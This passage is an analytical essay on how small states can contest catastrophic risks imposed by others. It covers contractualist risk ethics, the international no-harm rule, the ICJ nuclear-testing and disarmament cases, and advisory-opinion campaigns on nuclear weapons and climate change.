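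Contractualists try to avoid adding up harms across people. They ask whether any individual could reasonably reject the principle behind an act, comparing one person's complaint with another's. They disagree about whether to make that comparison before or after the outcome is known. Rüger examines the philosopher Johann Frick's case of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Beforehand (ex ante), the riskier vaccine offers every child better prospects. Afterwards (ex post), about a thousand children are dead, and each had a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg would have had.

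Rüger rejects Frick's ex ante view and prefers an amended ex post one. But judging risks by their outcomes could rule out aviation, since someone will certainly die in a crash. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* therefore looks for conditions under which people could justify routine, socially useful risks to one another. The timing dispute matters less when the people exposed have little to gain because, unlike the children, they have a complaint both before and after the event.

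### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a project would yield $1 trillion and carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone on Earth. With 8 billion people and a value of $1 million per life, the expected loss is 8 billion × $1 million × 0.0001, or $800 billion. The gain is larger, so the project passes a global cost-benefit test. One state has 100,000 people and would receive a millionth of the gain.

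| | People | Gain | Expected loss | Gain per person | Expected loss per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 8 billion | $1 trillion | $800 billion | $125 | $100 |
| Small state | 100,000 | $1 million | $10 million | $10 | $100 |

Everyone runs the same risk, but the small state's citizens get much less for it than the average person. If the gain had been divided equally, their state would have received $12.5 million and the project would have passed the test there too. Another $9 million, less than a thousandth of 1% of the proceeds, would cover the state's expected loss, but the global test doesn't require the promoters to pay it. *Risk Ethics* points out that when gains and losses are added together across people, a large enough advantage to one person can always justify a disadvantage to another.

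The global result is also sensitive to its assumptions. It reverses if the chance of disaster is above 0.0125%, or if a life is worth more than $1.25 million. The US Department of Transportation uses a value above $13 million when it assesses safety rules, which would put the expected loss at more than $10 trillion. Nobody could estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe to within a quarter of its true value.

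Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that for people outside a field, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. He imagines checking a revolver and finding it empty. He would say he knows it is unloaded, until someone points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger. His caution is reasonable because the stakes have changed. The small state has another reason for caution if the 0.01% figure comes from the people who expect to collect the trillion dollars.

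Even with perfect numbers, the calculation would leave out consent. The total is $800 billion whether every government has agreed to the project or refused it. Some people accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of death to climb a mountain, but that does not entitle anyone else to accept that risk on their behalf.

The sum also ignores irreversibility, because it treats this gamble as equal to the certain death of 800,000 people. Survivors of that loss could stop the project and punish those responsible, whereas the death of everyone would leave no survivors and no later generations. A defender of expected-value reasoning could answer that the calculation should include the future, which would make the loss far larger and might justify rejecting the project. That would correct this sum, but it would not answer the Stanford entry's objection that the method rules out extra caution about large disasters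 as such. The risk also grows with repetition. A hundred projects like this one would together carry about a 1% chance of killing everyone, even if nobody found any single project frightening.

Compensation fails for the simpler reason that nobody would survive to pay or receive it. Nozick suggested that people could benefit from compensation for their own deaths by selling the right to collect it while they were alive, but here the buyer would die too. Any payment would have to come beforehand, and if the state were free to refuse it, that would amount to buying consent. But a state of 100,000 people could then hold out for half the trillion, and if all 193 UN members had the same power, very little would go ahead.

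### The no-harm rule

International law gives exposed states some protection, but not a veto. Its no-harm rule requires states to take reasonable care that activities under their control do not cause significant harm to other states. The rule goes back to a dispute over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes damaged crops and timber across the border in Washington State. Canada agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the arbitrators held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that injures another state by fumes, if the injury is "of serious consequence" and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of it. They ordered controls on future emissions, but only after the United States had proved past damage.

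That standard of proof is hard to meet. Hansson describes a hypothetical chemical that raises the lung cancer rate among 1,000 people from 10% to 10.5%. No study could distinguish the five extra cases from chance. Cancers on the southern Marshallese atolls pose a similar problem.

In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the ICJ extended responsibility to dangers that a state had not been shown to create. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors. The court never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. It ruled that states must not knowingly allow others to use their territory to violate another state's rights.

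By 2010, a state's duties to its neighbours began before any harm had occurred. Argentina had sued Uruguay over pulp mills on the river between them, and the ICJ ruled that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment when a planned industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border. Uruguay had also broken a river treaty by authorising the mills without first informing the two countries' joint commission. But Argentina failed to prove harmful pollution, and the Court let the one completed mill keep running. It held that once negotiations had ended, Uruguay could build at its own risk.

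The Court described prevention in terms of due diligence, a standard of care under which a state is judged on its efforts and not only on the outcome. A government that assessed a plant, licensed it and inspected it properly may not be liable if the plant has an accident, but one that passed a law and never enforced it has not met the standard. A state must take more care when the activity is more dangerous.

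The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing and codifying international law, collected these duties in 19 articles in 2001. They cover any lawful activity whose physical consequences risk significant harm across a border, and they expressly include a low probability of disaster. If the invented project fell within them, the host state would have to assess the danger, require prior authorisation, notify the states likely to be affected and wait up to six months for their replies. It would then have to consult them and seek an "equitable balance of interests". If the talks failed, it could still go ahead, but it would have to take their interests into account. The articles are not a treaty, and the General Assembly has only commended them to governments.

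A state can break international law before it hurts anyone, at least by skipping required steps. In 2015 the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had acted unlawfully by building a road along a river bordering Nicaragua without first assessing its environmental impact, even though Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. The court granted Nicaragua a declaration to that effect but no money. Domestic negligence law usually gives people no claim for mere exposure to risk, however unreasonable, a rule that *Negligence Without Harm* (2022) explains and challenges.

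The precautionary principle, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, supports acting against a danger that scientists reasonably suspect but have not proved. A state that invokes the principle in court still needs evidence. In the pulp mills case, Argentina argued that precaution required Uruguay to prove the mill safe, but the Court disagreed.

The law thus gives exposed states information, a hearing and, if they can prove damage, a claim to reparation, but not a fair share of the benefits or the power to refuse the risk. The ICJ applied the no-harm rule to greenhouse gases in 2025. Applying it to AI would depend partly on whether software that crosses borders has physical consequences in the Commission's sense.

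### Being wronged and being right about the remedy

The housemate in Bowen's case is entitled to be furious about what the shooter did to her, but she is no better placed than anyone else to decide whether the best remedy is a lock, an eviction or a ban on revolvers. That depends on what will work and how it will affect other people.

People who have borne a risk often know things that outsiders have missed, as the Marshallese petitioners of 1954 did about the drinking water on Rongelap. Governments should take this knowledge into account when they design a remedy, but it is little help in judging how fast the world can give up coal or whether inspectors could verify a ban on some technology.

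A wronged state also has interests of its own. It may need money and accept a settlement that leaves its neighbours in danger. It may also demand a ban on an industry from which it gains nothing, even if the ban harms a third country, perhaps a poor one still trying to bring electricity to its villages. Fear can distort priorities too, as Nozick observed that people fear parts of a package even when they would welcome the whole.

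Nozick used a related worry to justify the state. As the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains, he held that people who enforce their own rights put everyone nearby at risk of open conflict, so a dominant protective agency may stop them if it compensates them. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that this justification fails at every step. Even if Warren is right, the danger to bystanders is reason enough to want someone other than the victim to choose the remedy.

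The country imposing the risk should not be the one to judge it, because it has at least as much reason to judge badly as the country exposed to it. In the Trail case, the two governments handed the decision to arbitrators with scientific advisers. The arbitrators had investigators study the fumes and the weather for several seasons. They then let the smelter stay open, with permanent sulphur limits that varied with the wind and the time of year.

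## Suing nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice

The Trail arbitrators could rule on the smelter because Canada and the United States had both agreed to the arbitration. Nuclear-armed states have rarely given such consent for cases about their weapons. A government that sues one at the ICJ must first show that both states have consented to the Court's jurisdiction, that they had a dispute on the day it filed, and that it has legal standing to bring the claim. Pacific governments went to the Court over nuclear weapons in 1973, 1995 and 2014. Each time, the Court ended the case without deciding whether a nuclear-armed state had broken the law.

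### Consent, a dispute and standing

States usually attach conditions to their consent to the Court's jurisdiction. *Nuclear Weapons Before the International Court of Justice* (Awmee, 2018) explains that a state accepting jurisdiction in advance can add reservations to its declaration. Britain's declaration excludes disputes with current and former Commonwealth members, so Tuvalu, Vanuatu, Barbados and Kiribati, where Britain tested hydrogen bombs, cannot use it to sue Britain. No other permanent member of the Security Council has a declaration in force, so states cannot use this route to sue the United States or China, where the leading AI developers are based. An applicant can still file against a state that has made no declaration and invite it to accept the case, but that state can decline.

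The Court has long defined a dispute as "a disagreement on a point of law or fact", or a conflict of legal views or interests. One state must have made a claim that the other positively opposes. The Court decides from the evidence whether a dispute exists, whatever the two governments say.

A state can normally sue only over a violation of its own rights. The exception is for duties that each party to a treaty owes to all the others. In 2022 the Court let The Gambia, a West African country of fewer than three million people, sue Myanmar under the Genocide Convention over the treatment of the Rohingya, although The Gambia had suffered no injury. The law on standing was more restrictive when Australia sued France half a century earlier.

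### Australia, New Zealand and Fiji against France

Australia and New Zealand filed separate cases on 9 May 1973 to stop French atmospheric nuclear tests at Moruroa, about 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland. The cases ran in parallel and had the same outcome.

France had a declaration in force, but it excluded "disputes concerning activities connected with national defence". Australia therefore relied mainly on the General Act of 1928, a League of Nations treaty on settling disputes that both countries had joined in 1931. France replied that the Act had lapsed with the League and that the Court was "manifestly not competent", and it sent nobody to the hearings.

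The International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France), Interim Protection* (1973) sets out Australia's three claims. Australia argued that all peoples had a right to be free from atmospheric tests, that fallout on its territory violated its sovereignty, and that the tests interfered with ships and aircraft on the high seas. As part of the second claim, it asserted a right to decide for itself whether its people should be exposed to artificial radiation. Australia was objecting to having a risk imposed on its people, since this claim did not depend on anyone falling ill. The first claim was harder to bring because it asserted a right that Australia shared with every other state. France answered that Australia's own radiation advisers had found no danger to health in any of their reports from 1967 to 1972, and that without proven damage France had broken no rule.

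On 22 June 1973 the Court ordered France, by eight votes to six, to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory while the case continued. To obtain this interim order, Australia needed only an apparent basis for jurisdiction and evidence that did not "exclude the possibility" of irreparable damage. That is a far lower standard than the "clear and convincing evidence" of the Trail award, which makes interim orders attractive to a state facing a danger it cannot yet prove. But the Court protected only the claim about fallout, and France held further atmospheric tests that July and August and again in the summer of 1974. Australia called this "a clear and deliberate breach" of the order. Lawyers disagreed at the time about whether such orders were binding, and the Court settled the question only in 2001, when it held that they are.

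Fiji, independent for less than three years and closer to Moruroa than Australia was, asked to join the case a week after it began. The Court postponed its decision on the request, and in December 1974 ruled that it had lapsed because there was no longer a case to join. The judges' declarations in the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France), Application to Intervene* (1974) suggest that Fiji would have struggled anyway. Fiji had neither joined the General Act nor filed a declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction. Judge Eduardo Jiménez de Aréchaga argued that a state could assert rights against France in this way only if it could have sued France itself. Two other judges, Hardy Dillard and Humphrey Waldock, thought the Court should at least have heard Fiji on the point. The Court has since let states that could not have sued intervene to protect their interests,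 but not as full parties, so a small state that wants a judgment of its own still needs its own right to sue.

### A promise that ended the case

In 1974 French officials made several public statements about the tests. On 8 June the president's office announced that France would be able to move to underground explosions after that summer's series. A note to New Zealand said the coming atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". On 25 July President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing told a press conference that he had made clear this round would be the last. On 11 October the defence minister said there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. When someone pointed out that he had left out "in the normal course of events", he agreed.

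Australia did not think this was enough. Its attorney-general, Lionel Murphy, told the Senate in September that in legal terms Australia had "nothing from the French Government which protects it" against more atmospheric tests. The International Court of Justice disagreed, holding in *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974) that a state can bind itself by a public statement if it intends to be bound, even when no other state has accepted the promise or given anything in return. The judges treated the French statements as such a promise, although France had made none of them to the Court and still maintained that its tests were lawful.

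The judges then considered what Australia really wanted. In a note of 3 January 1973, Australia had requested an assurance that the tests would stop, and its lawyers had repeated the request in court. France had now given that assurance, so the Court held by nine votes to six that the claim "no longer has any object".

Four of the dissenting judges, including Onyeama and Dillard, wrote in their *Joint Dissenting Opinion* that the Court was not justified in concluding that the claim had lost its object. Australia's application had also asked the Court to declare further atmospheric tests inconsistent with international law. The majority treated that declaration as merely a means of stopping the tests. A ruling on legality would have been much more useful to Fiji and other islands, which could have cited it against any state that tested in the future.

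A ruling on the merits might also have gone against Australia. Judge Sture Petrén, who voted with the majority, found no rule of customary law against atmospheric tests that spread fallout abroad. Judge André Gros thought Australia had disqualified itself by supporting earlier British and American tests. Australia got a legally binding promise without having to win either argument, and France never tested in the atmosphere again.

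France's promise did not cover underground tests. The Court had said that Australia and New Zealand could return if anything affected the basis of its judgments, and New Zealand did so in August 1995, when France was about to resume testing underground. The Marshall Islands, Samoa, the Solomon Islands and the Federated States of Micronesia asked to intervene, as did Australia, according to the United Nations' *Request for an Examination of the Situation*. On 22 September the Court dismissed New Zealand's request by 12 votes to three, reasoning that the 1974 case had concerned only atmospheric tests, and the islands' applications failed as a result. New Zealand's prime minister, Jim Bolger, complained in The Independent that the Court had decided on "purely technical grounds". Awmee also finds the ruling unpersuasive, because New Zealand's original application had referred to nuclear tests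 in general.

### The claim against nine states

On 24 April 2014, the Marshall Islands filed applications accusing the nine nuclear-armed states of failing to negotiate disarmament. The applications did not concern the nuclear tests on its own atolls. The country had filed its declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction exactly a year earlier. The timing mattered because Britain's declaration excluded any state whose own acceptance was less than 12 months old.

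The Marshall Islands based its claim against Britain on Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which both countries have joined. The article requires every party "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. The Marshall Islands argued that Britain had opposed efforts by most other states to begin such negotiations while modernising its weapons to keep them indefinitely. It asked the court to declare Britain in breach and order Britain to comply within a year, if necessary by starting the negotiations itself.

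India and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so the Marshall Islands needed a different rule that bound them. Customary international law arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, and it binds even states that have not signed a treaty. The ILA Reporter's *Nuclear Disarmament Reappears at the International Court of Justice* (2017) explains that the Marshall Islands argued the disarmament duty had become customary law. The country relied on the Court's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the judges unanimously recognised a duty to pursue in good faith and "bring to a conclusion" negotiations on nuclear disarmament.

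Davis (2016), in *The Nuclear Zero Lawsuits*, calls the legal grounds "shaky at best". She argues that Article VI requires only an honest effort to negotiate, and that the Marshall Islands confused this with success. She also describes the Court's 1996 finding as a direct quotation from Article VI, but the Court added the words "bring to a conclusion", which are not in the treaty, and explained that states must achieve a result as well as try. That helps the case against Britain considerably. The case against India and Pakistan was weaker, because the opinion also said that this double duty "formally concerns" the parties to the NPT. The opinion added that realistic disarmament needs the cooperation of all states, but this does not create a legal duty for those outside the treaty.

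Only Britain, India and Pakistan had made declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction that the Marshall Islands could invoke. In its applications against the other six states (China, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States), it invited them to accept jurisdiction, but none did, so those cases never entered the Court's official list.

Britain raised five objections, arguing that there was no dispute, that reservations in both countries' declarations excluded the case, that the Court could not rule without the other nuclear-armed states, and that a judgment would have no practical effect. According to The Wire, India pointed out that between 2003 and 2012 the Marshall Islands had voted for the General Assembly's yearly resolution on disarmament negotiations only once and had opposed it or abstained nine times, while India had consistently supported it.

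### The judgments of October 2016

On 5 October 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases because it found no dispute. It did not rule on Britain's other objections. The International Court of Justice's *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016) sets out the reasoning in the British case, which at first seems to favour the Marshall Islands. The Court rejected Britain's argument that a state must give notice of its claim before it sues, and held that an applicant needs neither a formal protest nor prior negotiations unless one of the declarations requires them.

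The Court then set a test that was hard to pass without one of those things. The evidence had to show that, when the case was filed, Britain "was aware, or could not have been unaware", that the Marshall Islands positively opposed its views. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, an applicant could create a dispute by suing, and the other government would have no chance to respond beforehand.

The Marshall Islands offered four kinds of evidence, beginning with its own speeches. In September 2013 its foreign minister urged nuclear-armed states at the UN to "intensify efforts to address their responsibilities". The Court read this as encouragement, since the speech did not accuse any state of breaking the law. At a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, in February 2014, the Marshall Islands went further, declaring that "States possessing nuclear arsenals are failing to fulfil their legal obligations". But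 Britain had not attended, the conference was about the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, and the speech did not say what Britain in particular had done wrong. The Marshall Islands pointed out that anyone could read the speech online. The Court held that such a general criticism did not call for a British reply, so it inferred nothing from Britain's silence.

The second kind of evidence was the lawsuit and the two sides' statements in court, which came too late. The third was the two states' voting records. In December 2013 the Marshall Islands had voted for an Assembly resolution calling for urgent compliance with disarmament obligations, and Britain had voted against it. The Court was wary of drawing conclusions from such votes, because a resolution can contain many proposals and a state may object to only one of them. The fourth was Britain's conduct, including its renewal of its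 nuclear weapons and its statements to Parliament in 2006 and 2010 that this was lawful. The judges accepted that conduct can help to show a dispute, but only alongside a sufficiently clear complaint.

The Court acknowledged that the suffering of the Marshallese gave their country "special reasons for concern about nuclear disarmament", but held that the country still had to meet the usual conditions for jurisdiction. It also noted that nobody had raised the matter with senior British officials when they visited the Marshall Islands before the lawsuit.

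The judges split eight to eight on whether there was a dispute with Britain, and President Ronny Abraham of France decided the question with his casting vote. The vote was nine to seven in the cases against India and Pakistan. Ranganathan (2017) explains in *Nuclear Weapons and the Court* that only Vice-President Abdulqawi Yusuf treated the three respondents differently. He found a dispute with Britain but none with India or Pakistan, because they had consistently supported disarmament negotiations.

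The eight judges on Britain's side included all six of the Court's judges from nuclear-armed states. The other two came from Italy and Japan, which rely on American nuclear protection. But two of the eight dissenters came from Slovakia and Australia, which are also American allies, so the split is not clear evidence that the judges voted with their governments. Another dissenter, Mohammed Bedjaoui, was chosen by the Marshall Islands under a rule that lets a party with no judge of its nationality on the Court choose one for the case.

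### The dissents, and the better ground for dismissal

The dissenters objected most to the awareness test. Yusuf's opinion calls it subjective and an "undesirable" departure from the Court's earlier decisions. In his dissenting opinion, Judge Patrick Robinson argued that those decisions called for an objective and flexible approach, and regretted that the majority had abandoned it. *Are We Fighting Yet?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the test to an earlier case in which the Court had merely observed that one government could not have been unaware of another's complaints. In 2016 the Court turned that factual observation into a requirement.

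This criticism is persuasive. Britain knew that most non-nuclear states thought it was neglecting Article VI, and nobody expected a letter from the Marshall Islands to change its policy. But a letter would have taken almost no effort, and it is reasonable to expect a government to tell another what it has done wrong before suing it.

The absence of the other nuclear-armed states was a more serious obstacle. In a 1954 case about gold taken from Rome, the Court refused to decide a claim because it would first have had to judge the conduct of Albania, which was not taking part. No state can negotiate disarmament alone, so a ruling on whether Britain had tried hard enough might have required a ruling on the United States and Russia too. Awmee thinks the Court should have dismissed the British case on this ground. Judge Peter Tomka found that there was a dispute but voted against going on to the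 merits, which made the second vote in the British case nine to seven. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Bhandari*, Judge Dalveer Bhandari agreed with the Court that there was no dispute, but he would have relied less on awareness and also ruled on the issue of the absent states.

The Marshall Islands could reply with a good precedent. In 1992 the Court let Nauru, another tiny Pacific country, sue Australia alone over land ruined by phosphate mining, although Britain and New Zealand had shared responsibility for governing Nauru. Australia settled the following year. But Nauru's claim was easier to separate from the absent states' conduct, because Australia had run the island day to day. The Marshall Islands would have done better to focus on what Britain had done by itself, such as modernising its weapons and voting against negotiations.

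### The suit in California

In its companion case against the United States, the Marshall Islands avoided the problem of consent by suing in an American court. It alleged only a breach of the NPT. Davis notes that the US government could not rely on sovereign immunity because the Marshall Islands sought no money. She thought the suit was savvier than it looked but would probably fail. A federal judge dismissed it in February 2015. The judge found that the Marshall Islands lacked standing, because an order to one government could not bring about negotiations that depended on many others, and that the Constitution left such questions to the president and Congress.

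In July 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the Marshall Islands' suit in California. It held that American judges could not enforce Article VI directly, because the treaty addressed governments and Congress had passed no law to give it effect in court. The judges in The Hague could apply the treaty but, unlike the court in California, could not compel the United States to appear.

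### Whether the suits did more harm than good

Davis had warned that the cases could damage the Court itself. Her longer article, *Hurting More than Helping* (2015), argues that they could lead Britain and India, the only major powers still under the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, to withdraw their acceptance of it. France had already withdrawn its declaration accepting that jurisdiction in January 1974, while the Nuclear Tests cases were pending, and the United States had withdrawn its own in the 1980s, during its dispute with Nicaragua.

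Britain continued to accept the Court's jurisdiction, but on 22 February 2017, less than five months after winning, it filed a narrower declaration. The new declaration excludes any dispute about nuclear weapons or nuclear disarmament unless all the other nuclear-weapon states in the NPT have consented and are taking part. It also excludes disputes substantially the same as one already brought before the Court, and requires six months' written notice of both the claim and the intention to sue. Before this change, the Marshall Islands could have corrected its mistake by writing to London and filing again. Davis was therefore partly right, although Britain might have added the restrictions after any nuclear lawsuit, even a better one.

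CSIS points to a second drawback, that the awareness test now applies to every applicant. This burden is real but manageable for a government that knows about the test. The Gambia, for example, sent Myanmar a diplomatic note in October 2019 and sued a month later. In 2022 the Court treated Myanmar's failure to answer such serious accusations as evidence of a dispute.

Defenders of the suits blame the Court. Alvarez-Jimenez wrote in *The International Law Gaze* that it had "bowed to nuclear weapons States", as it had in 1974. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which supported the litigation, stressed that the judges had never examined the merits. So no court has found that the nuclear-armed states are meeting their disarmament duty. The suits also received more press coverage than disarmament speeches usually do. The website of LCNP, an American lawyers' group whose director was on the legal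 team, lists reports by Reuters, the Associated Press and the *New York Times*.

It is harder to argue that the suits clarified the law. The Court repeated, as background, its 1996 wording on the duty to negotiate disarmament, but did not decide what that duty requires. It clarified only procedure, and in doing so ruled against the Marshall Islands. The campaign failed to obtain a ruling on the merits. A simple letter to Britain before filing might have won the vote on whether a dispute existed, though perhaps not the case.

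### What to do before filing

A government considering a lawsuit should first check its own and the respondent's declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction, along with any treaty between them that sends disputes to the Court. Reservations may rule out the case before the Court considers its merits. The government should also check whether its UN votes are consistent with its claim, since India was able to use the Marshall Islands' voting record against it. If they aren't, it should start voting differently well before it sues.

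The state bringing the case then needs to put the dispute in writing. In a diplomatic note, it should name the other state, the conduct and the legal rule, say plainly that the conduct breaks the rule, and ask for a reply by a certain date. Australia did most of this in its exchange with France in early 1973. France answered within five weeks that its tests were lawful, which left little doubt that the two governments disagreed.

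Warning the other side is risky, because many declarations allow a state to withdraw or amend its consent to the Court's jurisdiction with immediate effect. Withdrawing consent after a case is filed does not end the case, so an applicant has reason to keep quiet about its plans to sue until it files. It can still complain in writing early and often, as ordinary diplomacy, without mentioning a lawsuit. This no longer works against Britain, which now requires six months' notice of an intended suit and so has time to change its terms first.

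The last precaution is to ask for more than a promise to stop. Australia repeatedly requested an assurance that the tests would stop, sought no damages, and lost its chance of a ruling once France gave the assurance. A government that wants a judgment on legality should say in its first note that a promise to stop will not be enough, and should ask the Court to rule on past as well as future conduct. It should also claim compensation for any losses it has suffered, which such a promise would not cover.

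## Asking a court for an advisory opinion

By seeking an advisory opinion, a small state avoids the obstacles that defeated the Marshall Islands, because no state is sued and nobody has to prove that a dispute exists. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said that it gives its opinions "not to the States, but to the organ" that asked for them. A nuclear-armed state can oppose the request and argue its side, but it cannot end the case by withholding consent.

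### From question to answer

A few sympathetic governments and their lawyers usually draft the question. They need a majority in a UN body entitled to ask it, normally the General Assembly. After the vote, the UN Secretary-General sends the resolution to the Court with a dossier of documents, and the Court's registrar notifies every state that may appear. The Court sets a deadline for written statements and a later one for comments on them. It then holds public hearings, deliberates for some months and sends its opinion to the body that asked, whose members decide what to do with it.

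The International Court of Justice first checks that the question is a legal one and that the body was entitled to ask it. The Court may still decline to answer, but only for "compelling reasons", and it has never refused a request on that ground. *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) lists several arguments that opponents made against giving an opinion. They argued that the question was vague, that the General Assembly had not explained why it wanted an answer, and that a reply could harm disarmament talks or turn the judges into lawmakers. The Court rejected all of these arguments and also held that a question can be legal even if the motives behind it are political.

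Consent can still matter when the question is about a dispute between two states. When the Assembly asked about the Chagos Islands, Britain objected that Mauritius was using the UN to litigate a dispute that Britain had not agreed to take to court. The judges accepted that a lack of consent could justify refusing to answer, but they answered in 2019 because decolonisation was the Assembly's own concern. A question in general terms is therefore less open to this objection than one aimed at a particular government.

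Drafting the question is also difficult. In a discussion summarised by Landmark Chambers (2021), the international lawyer Antonios Tzanakopoulos warned that the wrong question could produce an unhelpful answer, and that even the right one does not guarantee a helpful answer because the Court interprets questions as it sees fit.

### The nuclear weapons opinion

Lawyers, doctors and peace campaigners began the first of these campaigns, the World Court Project, in 1992. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026) names four organisations that led it. They worked through two UN bodies as a safeguard, and one of the two attempts failed.

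The World Health Organization (WHO) was the first to ask, in 1993, whether using nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The Court refused by 11 votes to three to answer, because a specialised agency can ask only about matters within its own field. The judges reasoned that the WHO could prepare for the medical effects of a nuclear explosion, but those effects would be the same whether or not the explosion was lawful.

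The General Assembly has no such limit in practice. On 15 December 1994 it asked the International Court of Justice whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was "in any circumstance permitted under international law". The vote was 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, so fewer than half of the UN's members supported the request. According to the Court's overview, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 28 states filed written statements and 22 spoke at hearings in October and November 1995.

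Three of the 22 were Pacific island states: the Marshall Islands, Samoa and Solomon Islands. The Marshall Islands gave part of its time to Lijon Eknilang, who was a child on Rongelap when the fallout from Castle Bravo arrived. She described the illness that followed, her seven miscarriages, and babies born without bones. In a damages claim, the defendant would have demanded proof that radiation caused the miscarriages, but for an advisory opinion the judges needed only a general understanding of what the weapons do to people. They wrote of "untold human suffering" and damage to future generations. The mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had also testified, so it is impossible to say how much the islanders' evidence contributed.

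The opinion came on 8 July 1996, nearly 19 months after the request. All 14 judges agreed that no rule specifically authorises nuclear weapons, and 11 agreed that no rule bans them completely. They split seven to seven on the main question, so the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, used his casting vote. The Court held that using nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict. But it could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them in extreme self-defence, when its survival was at stake.

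That tie suggests more disagreement about ordinary uses than there was. Three of the seven judges who voted against the paragraph did so because they thought nuclear weapons were always unlawful. Ten of the 14 therefore thought using them would at least generally be unlawful. The exception still mattered greatly to the nuclear-armed states, which justify their arsenals as necessary for surviving an attack. By asking about "any circumstance", the Assembly had invited the judges to consider the one most favourable to those states.

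All 14 judges also recognised the duty to negotiate disarmament that the Marshall Islands invoked in 2014. Campaigners used this finding more than any other, although the Assembly had not asked about the duty. In December 1996 the Assembly called for the negotiations to begin, and it has repeated that call almost every year, but the nuclear-armed states have not begun them.

### Palau's attempt

On 22 September 2011 Palau's president, Johnson Toribiong, urged the Assembly to ask the Court for an advisory opinion on climate change. IISD (2011) reported that the Marshall Islands joined the call. Toribiong's question was based on the no-harm rule. He asked what states must do to ensure that activities under their control that emit greenhouse gases "do not damage other States".

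Palau recruited Grenada as a partner, along with an advisory panel that included the dean of Yale Law School. The United Nations' *Press Conference on Request for International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion* (2012) describes an event the following February at which Toribiong said he wanted consensus on the exact wording. His team reported "measured support" and conceded that some governments feared a court case would interfere with the climate negotiations. The United States was among those asking for clarification. Palau's ambassador, Stuart Beck, compared the opinion he hoped for to road signs, because drivers need to know how fast they may go.

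The campaign had 33 supporters by November 2012, including Germany, Ireland and Switzerland. *Inside the System, Outside the Box* (Beck and Burleson, 2014) cites a press report that island governments feared the United States and China would punish them by cutting aid. Palau had particular reason to worry because it depends heavily on American money under its Compact of Free Association. Palau never put a request for an advisory opinion to a vote.

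A simple majority would have been enough, as the organisers of the Guarini Center's 2012 event *Rethinking Climate Change* pointed out. But 33 countries were far from a majority, and Palau sought agreement on the wording first, which gave every reluctant government a way to delay. Governments were also in the early stages of negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and many did not want judges to settle questions they hoped to bargain over.

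### The students' question

Law students at the University of the South Pacific took up the idea in 2019. The Paris Agreement was in force by then, so governments could no longer object that a ruling would prejudge it. The students persuaded Vanuatu, which assembled a core group of 18 states to draft and promote the request. The group included Antigua and Barbuda, Samoa, Micronesia and Singapore, but also Germany, Portugal, New Zealand, Bangladesh, Morocco, Uganda and Vietnam, so a government in almost any region could hear about the proposal from a neighbour.

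They asked the court what states must do under international law to protect the climate from greenhouse gases, for the benefit of other states and of "present and future generations". They also asked about the legal consequences for states whose acts or omissions have caused significant harm, with respect to vulnerable countries, especially small islands, and to the people affected.

Palau had asked only about the duty. Vanuatu also asked, in the second part of its question, what follows from breaking that duty, which brought in reparation without mentioning money. The drafters opened with a list of laws for the Court to consider, including human rights treaties, the law of the sea and the duty of due diligence. If they had listed only the climate treaties, high-emitting states could have argued that no other law was relevant. The question did not name any country as responsible, so a government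 could support it without accusing an ally.

The Assembly adopted the request on 29 March 2023 without a vote. By then 132 states had co-sponsored it, enough to win any vote easily, so opponents had little to gain by forcing one. Because Vanuatu built a majority first, it had to give up much less for consensus than Palau, which had sought consensus before it had a majority.

### A shorter route through the law of the sea

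Antigua and Barbuda and Tuvalu had meanwhile bypassed the Assembly by going to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. Their agreement of 31 October 2021 created the Commission of Small Island States on Climate Change and International Law, which had nine members when the Tribunal ruled, as Our Today (2024) reported. The commission requested an advisory opinion on 12 December 2022, before the Assembly voted on Vanuatu's request.

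The Tribunal answered 17 months later, on 21 May 2024. It held unanimously that it had jurisdiction, which some governments had doubted. Most importantly, it classified greenhouse gas emissions as marine pollution, because the oceans absorb both carbon dioxide and heat. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not mention climate change, but it has strict rules on pollution, and the classification meant that those rules applied to emissions.

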